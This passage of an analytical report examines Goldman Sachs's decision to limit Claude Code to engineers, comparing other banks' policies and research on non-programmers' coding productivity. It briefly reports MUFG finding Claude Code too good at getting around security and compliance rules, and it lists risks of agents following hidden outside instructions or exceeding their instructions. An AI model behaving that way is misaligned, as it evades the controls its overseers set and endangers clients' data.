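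Argenti told the Observer in 2025 that giving an AI freedom to act is "a recipe for failure" if people can't understand and correct what it produces. He said that a person reviews everything Devin writes and that the code then goes through the same pipeline as anyone else's. Deutsche Bank holds its developers responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS. This gives them a reason to read the code but doesn't ensure that they do.

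Professional software has also failed badly at Goldman. According to the SEC (2015), on 20 August 2013, after the bank introduced new software for matching options orders, a configuration error turned orders that should have waited for certain conditions into live orders priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour. About 1.5 million options contracts were traded within minutes of the market's opening, though the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades. An employee had also lifted several automatic blocks that stop orders when too many go out at once. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

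The SEC found that Goldman's written policy on software changes lacked several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. The case therefore supports the idea that a bank's safety depends on its checks, but it gives less support to the idea that engineers are the safe people to trust with an agent. Engineers' programs can send orders to an exchange, while a trader's morning list can only mislead its reader, so an unread change by an engineer may do far more damage than an unread script by a trader.

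The reply to this objection is that an engineer's code has other protections even if nobody reads it properly. Automated tests still run, and the bank knows who made the change and can often reverse it. A trader's private script may have none of these protections, which leaves the trader as its only check. But a trader who talks to a client every day may see at once that the client didn't sell 25,000 shares yesterday, while an engineer could read the whole program and not know that anything was wrong.

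If checks on code are what keep a bank safe, access to Claude Code should depend on whether the code will be checked, but Goldman bases it on a person's job. An engineer can still use Claude Code to write a quick script that runs on a laptop and may skip the review and the pipeline, while a trader has lost it even if an engineer always rebuilds the trader's prototypes. However, a rule based on jobs is much easier to enforce, because a bank knows who its engineers are and can't easily know what every script is for.

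## The case for letting other staff build their own tools

Limiting coding agents by job keeps them from the people who know best what a trading tool should do. A trader knows which clients matter and which numbers look odd, while an engineer building the same tool has to ask. A bank could let traders start their own programs and apply its checks to what they build. An engineer could rebuild a trader's first version, or traders could work on a governed platform, a company-run environment where the bank has already set the data access, logging and approvals.

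### Prototypes that an engineer rebuilds

A trader who can't build tools has to write down what a tool should do, wait for an engineer to be free, and then try the result. Suppose the trader who wants the morning list asks for every client who sold more than double their monthly average, and an engineer builds it. On the first morning, half the list is pension funds that sell at the end of every month, which the trader would have excluded but didn't think to mention. The trader then has to wait for an engineer again to fix it. If each round takes two weeks, a tool that needs three rounds takes six weeks.

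With a coding agent, the trader sees the pension funds on the first run and can exclude them the same morning. After a week of use, the trader can show an engineer a working example, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a written request. The engineer may then replace all the code while preserving what the tool does.

Argenti described roughly this arrangement in July, and Gill Haus, chief information officer of JPMorgan's consumer bank, Chase, supports it. In TechTarget's *How AI is changing software development at JPMorgan Chase*, Haus said that people outside engineering "absolutely should" have these tools and work closely with engineers. But he compared their programs to a phone app built by a friend. The app may work well for the friend, who has probably never asked what would happen to a million customers if a data center failed, or what to do when someone wants to delete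 an account. An engineer rebuilding the morning list would have smaller questions of the same kind, such as what the program should do when a trade file arrives late.

Goldman has its own reasons to rebuild a trader's prototype. Argenti has said that AI agents must learn many "tricks and tribal knowledge" before their code fits the bank's systems, according to eFinancialCareers' *Goldman Sachs AI agents are difficult to turn into Goldman Sachs bankers*. The code has to follow Goldman's data standards and security protocols, and other developers must be able to maintain it. Argenti finds the unwritten rules the hardest to capture. A trader is unlikely to know them, so a prototype can work and still be unfit to become a permanent part of the bank's software.

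This gap may shrink. Goldman is interviewing its best engineers and studying their output to build their habits into its agents. Argenti was talking about agents for developers, but Goldman could build the same habits into agents that traders use, which would leave engineers less to rebuild.

A prototype also passes on its author's mistakes. If the trader's script counts cancelled orders as sales, the engineer may assume the trader wants them counted and reproduce the error. The trader can reduce this risk by including a few cases with known answers with the program, which the engineer can turn into automated tests. Even so, some engineers complain about repairing other people's AI-written code, and the time they spend doing so reduces the saving.

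Handing very small tools over to engineers makes little sense. Suppose a script saves one trader 15 minutes a day, or about 60 hours over 240 working days. If an engineer needs 80 hours to build and test a proper version, the bank loses time in the first year, and the engineer almost certainly has more valuable work to do. The trader could make a rough version in an afternoon, but if an engineer must then rebuild it, the bank still spends the 80 hours. If 20 traders would use the script, though, it saves 1,200 hours a year and the rebuild is clearly worthwhile.

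AI is also making engineers faster, which weakens the argument about waiting for them. Denis Roux, chief information officer of Deutsche Bank's investment bank, said in June 2026 that backlogs that once took months were clearing in weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, but he declined to quantify the effect. If Goldman's engineers have sped up in the same way, a trader may no longer wait long for a small tool. But faster engineers can still misunderstand a request, so the argument about passing on requirements is less affected.

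### What strats suggest about combining the two skills

Goldman's strats avoid the handover. A strat who prices options understands both the contract and the program, so nobody has to translate the trader's problem into a specification. Goldman employs people in this role and, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source, let them keep the coding tools, which suggests that the bank values having one person who knows the market and can write software.

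This only partly supports wider access, because strats had this combination of skills before coding agents existed. An agent can write Python for a trader, but it doesn't give the trader the habit of testing a calculation against a known answer. Some traders already have that habit, and some studied computer science. A rule based on job titles excludes them along with colleagues who have never looked at code.

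Strats also weaken the argument that other staff need Claude Code to build prototypes. Many strats work alongside traders, so a trader with an idea may be able to ask someone a few desks away who still has Claude Code. That person can build the first version in an hour while the trader watches and corrects it. Whether this works depends on how many strats there are and how busy they are, and neither is public. A banker preparing a merger presentation may have no strat nearby.

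### The MUFG compliance team that learned to build

People outside engineering can also learn some of the skill. A compliance team at Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), one of Japan's largest financial groups, has done so. The team checks that MUFG's investments worldwide comply with the Bank Holding Company Act, an American law that restricts which businesses a bank may own. The Japanese technology site @IT reported on a talk by three team members in September 2026.

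The team had kept its records in Microsoft Access and Excel, and checked data on tens of thousands of companies and funds by hand. It decided to replace the Access and Excel files with a system built on a low-code platform, which lets people assemble much of a program from ready-made parts. The new system imports investment data from MUFG's companies, does the calculations and legal classifications, and prepares the reports.

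Its members had almost no experience of software development. Before they built anything, they helped manage the project, tracking progress and quality and dealing with the outside developers. This taught them how to explain what they needed. They began to work out the need behind each colleague's request instead of passing the request on word for word, and they described that need with sketches of screens and diagrams of the data. The developers built small pieces, and the team tried each one and asked for changes.

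After about a year, the system met its original requirements, but the team still wanted some parts to be different. One member, Tanaka, then built a screen by pair programming with a developer from a partner company, the two of them working on the same code together. Tanaka also chose to develop a small feature that engineers had not gotten to because other work had higher priority. It brought another department's Excel cross-table into the system.

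Tanaka doesn't want the team to build everything itself. The compliance staff lead on what to build and why, including the legal reasoning and the exceptions, while MUFG's technology department and its partners help with the design, construction and quality.

The talk was at a conference run by OutSystems, which sells the low-code platform, so the speakers were unlikely to say much about failures. @IT's report gives no figures for errors or time saved and doesn't mention coding agents. The example does show that non-engineers in a heavily regulated job can build part of a serious system, one that must keep evidence for the authorities. Building it also took a year of close work with developers, far more support than a trader gets from a Claude Code license.

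### How BNY lets its employees build agents

BNY, the American bank formerly called BNY Mellon, builds most of its controls into the platform. The bank looks after securities and moves money for other institutions, and had $59.4 trillion in assets under custody or administration in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). A serious error there could affect much of the financial system.

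BNY launched its platform, Eliza, in 2023. Eliza offers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, and about 50,000 people, or 97% of the bank, work on it, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* says "any BNY employee" may build on Eliza and reports that most of the bank's AI builders now come from outside engineering.

Employees have to complete training before they can use Eliza. Fortune (2024) reported that they could build agents after a two-hour session on handling data safely and double-checking answers. Engineers in each business line also adapted the platform for their colleagues. By late 2025, 99% of staff had completed the training, up from just over a third that January.

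An agent built on Eliza is probably much narrower than Claude Code. Forrester's examples include agents that summarize risk reports and prepare material for clients. CIO Dive reported that BNY was adding Google's Gemini Enterprise so that employees could build agents to parse financial reports and analyze past trends. None of these accounts describes employees outside engineering using an agent that can run any command on their own computers. BNY lets everyone build agents but decides which tools they can use. Only a "select group" was trying ChatGPT Enterprise, an outside product, in December 2025, according to OpenAI (2025).

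### Data and approvals on Eliza

BNY's *Technology & Innovation* says that Eliza gives employees access to "approved datasets". Watt Wanapha, the bank's deputy general counsel, told OpenAI that the platform applies the same standards for permissions, security and oversight to every model and tool. BNY applies the strictest controls to what it calls digital employees. These are agents that do jobs such as checking payment instructions, and they have their own logins and human managers. Each gets only the access its task requires, and the bank logs every action with the reason for it.

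A platform can also prevent a leak like the one in the deal tracker example by keeping the agent, its data and its output in one place with one set of permissions. The bank then doesn't have to rely on the banker noticing where a file went.

OpenAI's account of BNY describes three groups that review new uses of AI:

- A data use review board considers proposals. Its members cover privacy, cybersecurity, engineering and intellectual property, among other subjects.
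- A release board looks at a project again before it goes into production, meaning regular use by the business.
- The Enterprise AI Council, made up of senior staff, evaluates uses that are new or could have a large effect.

Employees seem to face fewer hurdles when they build their own agents. Eliza at first allowed only private agents, which nobody but the author could use. Some teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues.

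A BNY trader who wanted the morning list might pick a model on the bank's platform, connect it to approved trade data and describe the list. The agent could still count cancelled orders as sales, and a board might not review it while it stayed private. But whoever approved the data might already have removed or labelled the cancelled orders, the error could reach at most ten colleagues, and the bank would know that the agent existed. The release board would have to consider the agent before the whole trading floor could use it.

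The small tools that don't justify an engineer's time are therefore better suited to a platform than to a handover. But the bank has to build the platform and staff the boards. Goldman's AI platform took almost two years to build, and most small banks couldn't afford one.

### What BNY's 400 solutions are

BNY now reports more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions" in production, a figure PYMNTS cited when it contrasted BNY with Goldman. BNY doesn't say who built them, so the figure doesn't show that its traders, lawyers and salespeople have built 400 working applications. BNY describes the solutions as ranging from predictive analytics and automation to anomaly detection (spotting unusual transactions or other data). Much of this sounds like work for data scientists and engineers, and BNY says it still needs both to create models and build AI systems.

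Most BNY employees' agents evidently stay with the people who built them or a few colleagues. According to OpenAI's account, about 20,000 employees were building agents in December 2025, but the bank had just over 125 tools in production, or about one for every 160 builders. Staff didn't build all of those tools alone, as the bank's central AI team worked with other departments on the first ones, including an assistant that reviews supplier contracts.

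The number of solutions BNY has in production has grown quickly, to about 220 in April 2026 and then to more than 400. A regional version of BNY's page still gives the old figure of 125. BNY doesn't publicly define "solution", so some of the growth could come from counting more kinds of program.

It would be more useful to know how many proposals the boards reject and how often an employee's agent causes a mistake, but BNY has published neither number. Almost everything known about Eliza comes from BNY, from a company that sells AI models to BNY, or from Forrester, which sells advice on projects like this one. These sources are reliable enough on how the platform works, but they are weak evidence that it is safe.

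Goldman's AI platform already has many of the same parts, such as data permissions and IDs for agents. It is not public whether a Goldman trader can build an agent there. If traders can, Goldman and BNY are much more alike than PYMNTS's comparison suggests.

### Where other banks draw the line

MUFG has built an in-house alternative to Claude Code, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*, which is based on an interview with Stu Taylor, who heads AI for the group's global markets business outside Japan. MUFG found Claude Code too good at obtaining information and getting around the bank's security and compliance rules. That concern applies to engineers as well as traders, and MUFG addressed it by changing the software. The public part of the interview doesn't cover which employees may use the in-house version.

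But MUFG has not given up Claude Code. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's Japanese cloud business announced that MUFG's main bank was using it for development work through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, according to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026). The two reports are compatible because Taylor's job covers markets outside Japan, while the announcement concerns the bank's own system development. It is unclear whether the in-house version is still in use.

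Other MUFG employees can build simpler tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the bank is giving about 35,000 of them ChatGPT Enterprise after compulsory training, and that in four months they made more than 1,800 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a particular job. That is about one for every 19 employees, so most either used a colleague's or did without.

Deutsche Bank's published policy is mainly about developers. In *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*, Reeves (2026), who runs the bank's engineering platforms, says that developers have GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, may never deploy AI-written code without review, and remain accountable for every line. PYMNTS puts the number of developers at more than 15,000, which is plausible because the Reuters report implies a technology staff of about 20,000.

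Other employees at Deutsche Bank get at least an occasional chance to build. Deutsche Bank (2026) announced that more than 4,000 people in 21 locations spent 24 hours in July 2026 making AI prototypes in mixed teams, with technical experts available to help. This is close to the prototype model, with the engineers present from the start. But the bank doesn't say how many participants came from outside technology, or how many of the prototypes were later rebuilt.

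JPMorgan gives most of its staff a general assistant, LLM Suite. About 250,000 employees have it, though branch and call-center staff do not, according to CeFPro Connect. American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* reported that the bank tests each model for safety and security before adding it, and connects the assistant to the bank's own data. JPMorgan's engineers also have coding assistants and an agent that writes and runs software tests. An engineer still reviews the results, according to IT Brew's *How JPMorgan Chase is using AI agents* (2026). Haus's support for giving coding tools to other staff is the clearest public endorsement of the idea from a large bank, but he didn't say how many of those staff already have them.

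| Bank | Engineers' tools | What other staff have | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Claude Code, GitHub tools, Devin | In-house chat assistant; strats reportedly keep the coding tools | Job role, then code review and automated checks |
| BNY | Eliza, with advanced training | Agents they build on Eliza | Approved data, and boards that review tools before production |
| MUFG | Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock | ChatGPT Enterprise and custom GPTs; one compliance team uses low-code | Compulsory training for ChatGPT; developers support the low-code work |
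| Deutsche Bank | GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist | Prototypes at a 24-hour event | Review before use; developers answer for their code |
| JPMorgan | Coding assistants and a testing agent | LLM Suite for most staff | The bank vets models; engineers review code |

None of the other four banks is publicly known to give most of its traders and bankers a tool like Claude Code, so Goldman's rule is fairly ordinary. BNY's policy is more unusual because it encourages tens of thousands of people to build something, though with tools the bank has limited in advance.

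### Whether restrictions push staff to unapproved tools

Another common argument for wider access is that people who lose a useful tool will find a replacement without telling their employer. The bank would then face the same risk without any logs. Goldman's rule frustrated some traders, so this is a reasonable worry.

The evidence that employees use AI tools despite restrictions is old and thin. In August 2024, OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* cited, without giving a percentage, a survey by the cybersecurity company ExtraHop in which many companies that restricted AI applications said their employees tended to use them anyway. ExtraHop sells products that monitor company networks, so it benefits if employers worry about unauthorized use. The survey also covered AI applications in general, and opening a chatbot in a web browser is far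 easier than running a coding agent on a bank's files. The survey can't show how traders behaved after losing Claude Code in 2026.

The same article drew a more modest lesson, that companies should offer a safe alternative. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT and 18 months later released LLM Suite to 60,000 employees. Goldman's traders still have the GS AI Assistant, so they would be tempted to use outside tools mainly for tasks that involve reading many files and running a program.

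That work is also harder to do in secret, because the files are on the bank's computers, where Goldman limits what staff can install. For a long time, MUFG's main bank went further and used virtual desktops and stripped-down terminals for security, according to HeadTopics' *三菱UFJ銀行がDX/AX推進を加速する次世代PC基盤の構築をデル・テクノロジーズ製品群で実現*. A virtual desktop keeps an employee's programs and files on a machine in a data center, and the terminal mostly just displays them. But this slowed work as staff moved to remote working and cloud services, and the bank has since built a new PC system.

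Locked-down computers can't stop a trader from describing a problem to a chatbot on a personal phone and typing the answer into a spreadsheet at work. This is slow, and impractical for a month of trade files, but it could reveal a client's name or a position. A trader could also ask the approved assistant for a spreadsheet macro, if Goldman allows that, and run it on the trading floor without an engineer reviewing it or anyone breaking a rule about Claude Code.

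## Whether staff outside engineering gain from coding agents

People without programming training can now build small working programs with AI, and many say it is quick. Whether their employers gain is much less certain. A trader may build a tool in an afternoon and not notice that it is wrong, or build a good one that takes up more of engineers' time than it saves. No public study appears to track these outcomes for non-programmers at a bank, so the evidence has to be pieced together from students, hobbyists, professional developers and the banks' own announcements.

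### How much time the builder saves

Most of the evidence that non-programmers save time is self-reported. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, sorted 132 descriptions of what vibe coding was like. Of these, 64% described fast, easy success, 13% a struggle to get the prompts right, and 11% a program that broke down or that the person abandoned. These figures probably overstate how often vibe coding succeeds, because people are more likely to write about an app they built in an hour than about one they gave up on. The figures also include accounts by developers.

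A larger review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), drew on 144 sources to see whom vibe coding is for. Of these, 78% address novices or non-programmers and 53% address experts, with some addressing both. The review recorded only each source's intended audience, so it doesn't show how the two groups differ.

One detailed case resembles what a trader might do. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who needed an app to manage school trips for herself and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio generate the app, tested it and worked through its bugs. The paper concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can get non-programmers the apps they need without an expert. That is believable, but one success doesn't show how many people fail. She was also not a complete beginner, since she had taken an online course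 in Google's AI tools and made more than 20 other things during it.

There is better evidence on office work outside programming. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a randomized experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. The assistant improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained the most. Goldman's traders and bankers are mostly well educated, so their gains might be smaller. The experiment is also better evidence for giving staff an AI assistant, which Goldman still does, than for giving them a coding agent.

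### Two trials with trained developers

Researchers have measured trained developers more carefully. The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers chose at random which tasks allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

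Those results come from tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help, cutting the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. But the margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

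METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would bar AI from half their work, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and some participants ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured.

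Neither trial's results apply directly to traders. The developers could do every task without AI, in code they knew well, so the trials compared programming with AI to programming without it. Without a coding agent, a trader who can't program has to use a spreadsheet, ask an engineer, or go without a tool. An agent could therefore save a trader far more time than it saves a developer. But the developers could read what the AI wrote and reject it, which many traders can't do.

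The gap between how long work feels and how long it measurably takes probably also applies to staff outside engineering, since nothing about it seems specific to programmers. The frustration of Goldman's traders at losing Claude Code is therefore weak evidence of how much it sped up their work, though they may be right that it did.

### Whether the tools do what their builders think

Non-programmers seem to know that AI-written code can be wrong, but they are less able to do anything about it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. All three groups gave similar answers about quality. For example, they agreed that AI-written code can look correct and then misbehave.

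When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

Fawzy and colleagues then examined what explained these differences. Once they accounted for how long each person had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how much they programmed without AI, being a non-developer no longer predicted how someone behaved. People who programmed more without AI checked AI-written code more often, and each step up the survey's scale raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. If this is right, a job title is only a rough guide to who will be careful, and a trader who writes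 Python at weekends may check code about as well as many engineers do.

The survey is a limited guide for Goldman. It relies on what people say they do, and 54 people per group is too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups. Only 28% of the non-developers vibe coded for work, and about 6% used Claude, while most used ChatGPT. A trader with money and clients at stake may be more careful than someone making a hobby app.

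Some software training doesn't make people confident that they can check code either. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), software students close to graduation built projects with coding agents, most often Claude Code. 61% thought they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could tell whether the code was correct, and more than half doubted they could fix an error without help. Confidence is an imperfect guide to skill, and students may underrate themselves. Still, if people who have studied software for more than three years doubt they can check an agent's work, most traders probably should too.

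Their doubts are reasonable, because the AI makes mistakes that a user has to catch. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial service for vibe coding. Each built four web applications, including a scheduler for workshop speakers and a shop with promotional codes. The researchers then asked for a new feature, a reorganization of the code and a change to an existing feature. After each stage, they checked the program against what they had written down in advance. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

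The test is harsher than real use in one way, because the researchers fixed the prompts in advance, while a real user who saw a failure could ask the AI to correct it. But the test's design also shows why a tool that works on the first day needs retesting later. The trader with the morning list will want to add a column or exclude the pension funds, and each change can break something that used to work.

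How easily a user sees a failure depends on what the program does. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) notes that an app with buttons and screens suits vibe coding because the user can see how it behaves, even though it would take a long time to build by hand. Most tasks in that study were of this kind, and people with stronger computer science results and writing skills did better at them. Errors are much harder to see in a program that models a trading position, because a wrong number looks like a right one. Results from visual apps therefore probably overstate how well staff would do with the tools that matter most on a trading floor. They are a better guide to the graphics and presentations that some staff made.

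Trusting an AI beyond its ability can do harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an older experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution on a task the model couldn't handle. Today's models can do far more, so the figure is of historical interest, but users still have to recognize when a task is too hard for the model.

### Repair and upkeep by engineers

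When a trader hands over a prototype, the trader saves time but an engineer has to repair it. Some engineers in finance are fed up with AI-written code. WatersTechnology's *‘Vibe coding is burning us out’* takes its title from a complaint by a senior engineer at a mid-sized data company. Others interviewed for the article expected the practice to last. The article is evidence of frustration among engineers, but it doesn't report how many hours they spend on repairs, and the engineer quoted doesn't work at a bank.

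The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks how software teams work, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. This may not be a net loss, because review is a small part of a developer's week, and doubling it can take fewer hours than a modest rise in output is worth. It is also unclear from the data whether AI caused all of the increase.

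AI-assisted code is not always harder to take over. In the experiment behind *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended code written by a developer they didn't know, who had worked either with or without an AI assistant. They were an estimated 12.5% faster with the AI-assisted code, but the range of likely values included no difference and a small disadvantage. Because developers wrote the original code, it was probably in better shape than a trader's prototype would be.

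Coding agents may cause more trouble for staff outside engineering than chat assistants do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an agent with a chatbot among 59 computer science students at two American colleges. The agent's users were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. They needed about 6 prompts for the first task, while chatbot users needed about 12. To extend the program, agent users needed about 7 prompts and chatbot users about 5.

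This is close to the choice Goldman made for its traders, who lost an agent and kept a chat assistant. But the students had more than five years of programming experience on average. Someone who can't read code will understand little of a program whichever tool wrote it, so the chatbot's advantage may be smaller for most traders. An engineer who takes over the program would have the same difficulty either way, because the trader who made it can't explain how it works.

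The programs that staff build may also go unused. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues in which AI coding tools increased developers' commits (saved changes to code) more than their finished projects and releases. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use didn't rise to match. A bank that counts the programs its traders make could easily overestimate their value.

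### A break-even example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a trader and the bank can reach different conclusions about the same tool.

Suppose a trader uses a coding agent to build the morning list in 6 hours, including testing. Like the small script described earlier, the list saves 15 minutes a day, or 60 hours a year. An engineer spends 10 hours reviewing and repairing the program, then 2 hours a month maintaining it.

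- Time spent: 6 + 10 + (2 × 12) = 40 hours
- Gain in the first year: 60 − 40 = 20 hours

The trader spends 6 hours and saves 60, a net gain of 54, while the engineer loses 34. An assessment that leaves out the engineers would miss that loss. The bank still gains overall unless it values an engineer's hour at more than about 1.6 times a trader's (54 ÷ 34).

The table changes one number at a time:

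| Change | Gain or loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | +20 hours |
| Building takes 12 hours instead of 6 | +14 hours |
| Review and repair take 20 hours instead of 10 | +10 hours |
| Maintenance takes 4 hours a month instead of 2 | −4 hours |
| The list saves 7.5 minutes a day instead of 15 | −10 hours |
| Five traders use the list instead of one | +260 hours |

The gain depends mostly on how many minutes the list saves each day and how many people use it. With one user, the bank breaks even at 10 minutes a day. If the trader spends 5 minutes every morning checking the list against the trade records, the whole gain is gone. If the trader believes the list saves 15 minutes a day but it saves only 9, the bank would lose 4 hours over the year. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their time by a larger proportion than that.

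Building time matters less once an agent has made it short. If the same trader needed 30 hours to write the program by hand, the bank would lose 4 hours in the first year, so the agent makes the project worthwhile. But cutting the agent's 6 hours to zero would add only 6 hours to the gain. People do most of the remaining work. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), researchers built web applications without writing any code themselves, and they spent at least as much time checking the code as the AI spent on its part, and often more.

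The calculation leaves out the price of the tool and the effect of mistakes. One wrong list that takes 20 hours to sort out would cancel the first year's gain. The calculation also leaves out benefits other than time, such as spotting a large seller before a competitor does, and one good trade could be worth more to a trader than all the hours in the table.

### Churchman's warning about reasoning skill

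Chris Churchman, the Goldman partner who runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients, has raised another possible drawback. According to HotNews' *Un important bancher explică paradoxul cu care se confruntă Wall Street*, he said on Goldman's podcast that there was a huge danger of people handing their reasoning over to AI models and ending up with "cognitive atrophy", unable to reason from first principles. Junior traders, for example, learn by answering clients' requests for prices while experienced colleagues supervise. Churchman said the bank could automate that work, but he wondered whether it would then still have senior traders who fully understood it.

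This is an opinion, though from someone who has run a currency trading business. The evidence for it is limited. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, participants also did a second exercise without AI, and their performance still varied with education. This suggests that using the assistant didn't give them the underlying skill. It doesn't show that they lost existing skills, and a single session could hardly detect a decline that Churchman expects over a career.

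Churchman's warning also doesn't explain Goldman's rule well, because the bank lets everyone use the GS AI Assistant, which can do a junior banker's reasoning as readily as Claude Code can. A trader who automates the morning list mostly avoids clerical work, but having an agent model a position is closer to what Churchman fears.

### What Goldman has measured

Argenti has described several ways of measuring what AI does for Goldman, all designed for engineers. In March 2025, according to Finextra, he looked at how often developers used their coding assistants and how much of the suggested code they accepted. By May 2026 he preferred to measure how fast a team went from an idea to a finished product, and whether its backlog was shrinking. Goldman can see how much AI each employee uses, but Argenti told Business Insider that this was like watching a single player on the field, Quiroz-Gutierrez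 reported.

In Turin in October 2026, Argenti said the bank had also counted how often developers committed code, but nobody could link those counts to dollars. Results had improved in the previous six months or so, and teams were finishing three-month projects in two months, according to Constantin. Some projects that would once have been left out of the budget now paid for themselves.

A team that always finished in two-thirds of the time could complete 50% more projects a year. That would be 150% of its earlier capacity, well above the 120% or 130% Argenti had mentioned in March. The tools may have improved, or he may have picked a good example for a conference audience. He didn't say how many projects he had in mind or how the bank had estimated the original three months. The figure is encouraging for Goldman's engineers, but it doesn't cover traders.

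Argenti's preferred measure could make traders' work look bad. A small tool that a trader builds and uses alone was probably never on an engineering team's backlog, so finishing it doesn't shorten the backlog. If the trader hands a prototype to engineers, the backlog grows. There is no public evidence that Goldman's review judged productivity this way, but if it did, it may have counted the engineers' repairs and missed the traders' savings.

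### Returns that banks report

Other banks' figures are not much help. Bloomberg reported in October that only 12 of the 50 largest banks had publicly attributed returns to AI (carried by NDTV Profit as *How Soaring AI Bills Are Vexing Wall Street Executives*). The number comes from Evident, a company that ranks banks on their use of AI. Evident's index uses only public information, according to The Indian Express' *JPMorgan clinches top spot again* (2026), so the other 38 may include banks that measured returns but kept them private.

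The 12 also include banks that have only projected a return. The number is up from eight, according to Minfin's *Банки начали считать прибыль от ИИ* (2026). One of them is the British bank Lloyds, which put the benefit of generative AI at about £50 million in 2025 and expects more than £100 million this year. Evident plans to start scoring banks on actual results in 2027.

Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) gives a separate, higher count of 16 banks that put a number on the value of AI across the whole group, presumably because Evident defined the two counts differently. On the same page, Evident reports that the 50 banks announced 93 new uses of AI in the second quarter of 2026 and disclosed an outcome for 27% of them, down from 41% in the previous quarter. Only about one in ten of the roughly 25 uses with a disclosed outcome came with a reported rise in revenue.

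The research firm FXC Intelligence found 13 banks that said they used AI for writing or checking code, and 11 of them had published data on productivity gains. Only 6 of the 13 banks that had adopted AI for writing and analysis, which is closer to what bankers do, had published such data. FXC Intelligence suggests that coding may be easier to track or to present to investors. A bank could therefore conclude that engineers benefit more than traders when it has only measured the engineers' gains better.

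### What Goldman's review would have had to measure

To measure whether traders gain from Claude Code, Goldman would have needed to compare traders who had it with similar traders who had only the GS AI Assistant. Comparing them with people who had no AI would credit Claude Code with help that the assistant already gives. The bank could have randomly chosen who got the tool first among those who wanted it, and given it to the rest three months later. Without random selection, the users would mostly be the keenest people, who might have done well anyway.

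It would also have needed four kinds of record:

- How long particular jobs took, such as preparing the morning list, measured by the clock instead of by asking the trader.
- How often the tools gave wrong answers when someone ran them on data with a known result.
- How many hours engineers and strats spent reviewing, repairing and maintaining the tools.
- How many tools people were still using six months later, and how many colleagues shared each one.

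Results for traders and bankers should be separate, because a banker's graphic for a client is easier to check than a trader's model of a position. The bank could also have looked at whether traders who already knew how to program did better. If they did, a short programming test would be a more accurate way to decide who gets Claude Code than job title.

Even a careful review could have been inconclusive. METR's second experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR couldn't rule out that AI made no difference. Goldman had only months, an unknown number of users, and traders who might well have objected to being in the group without the tool. If the review was inconclusive, the bank would have had to decide mainly on risk or cost, and its spokesperson could still truthfully say it had assessed productivity.

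## Whether the risks can be contained without barring users

If Goldman couldn't establish how much its traders gained from Claude Code, the decision would have depended more on what could go wrong. "Risk management", the phrase the bank's spokesperson used, could refer to several harms, and a control that stops one may do nothing about another. These four matter most for a coding agent at a bank:

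- Confidential data leaves the bank. For example, the agent puts client orders into a message or file that goes outside.
- An outsider steers the agent by hiding instructions in something it reads.
- The agent exceeds its instructions. Nobody is attacking the bank, but the agent gets around an obstacle in a way the trader would not have allowed.
- The code runs but gives wrong numbers, as when the morning list counts cancelled orders as sales.

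The harms overlap, since an outsider who steers an agent usually wants data. Goldman hasn't said which harms worried it. Restricting access by job makes the most sense for harms that an engineer would prevent but a trader would not.

### How an outsider can steer an agent

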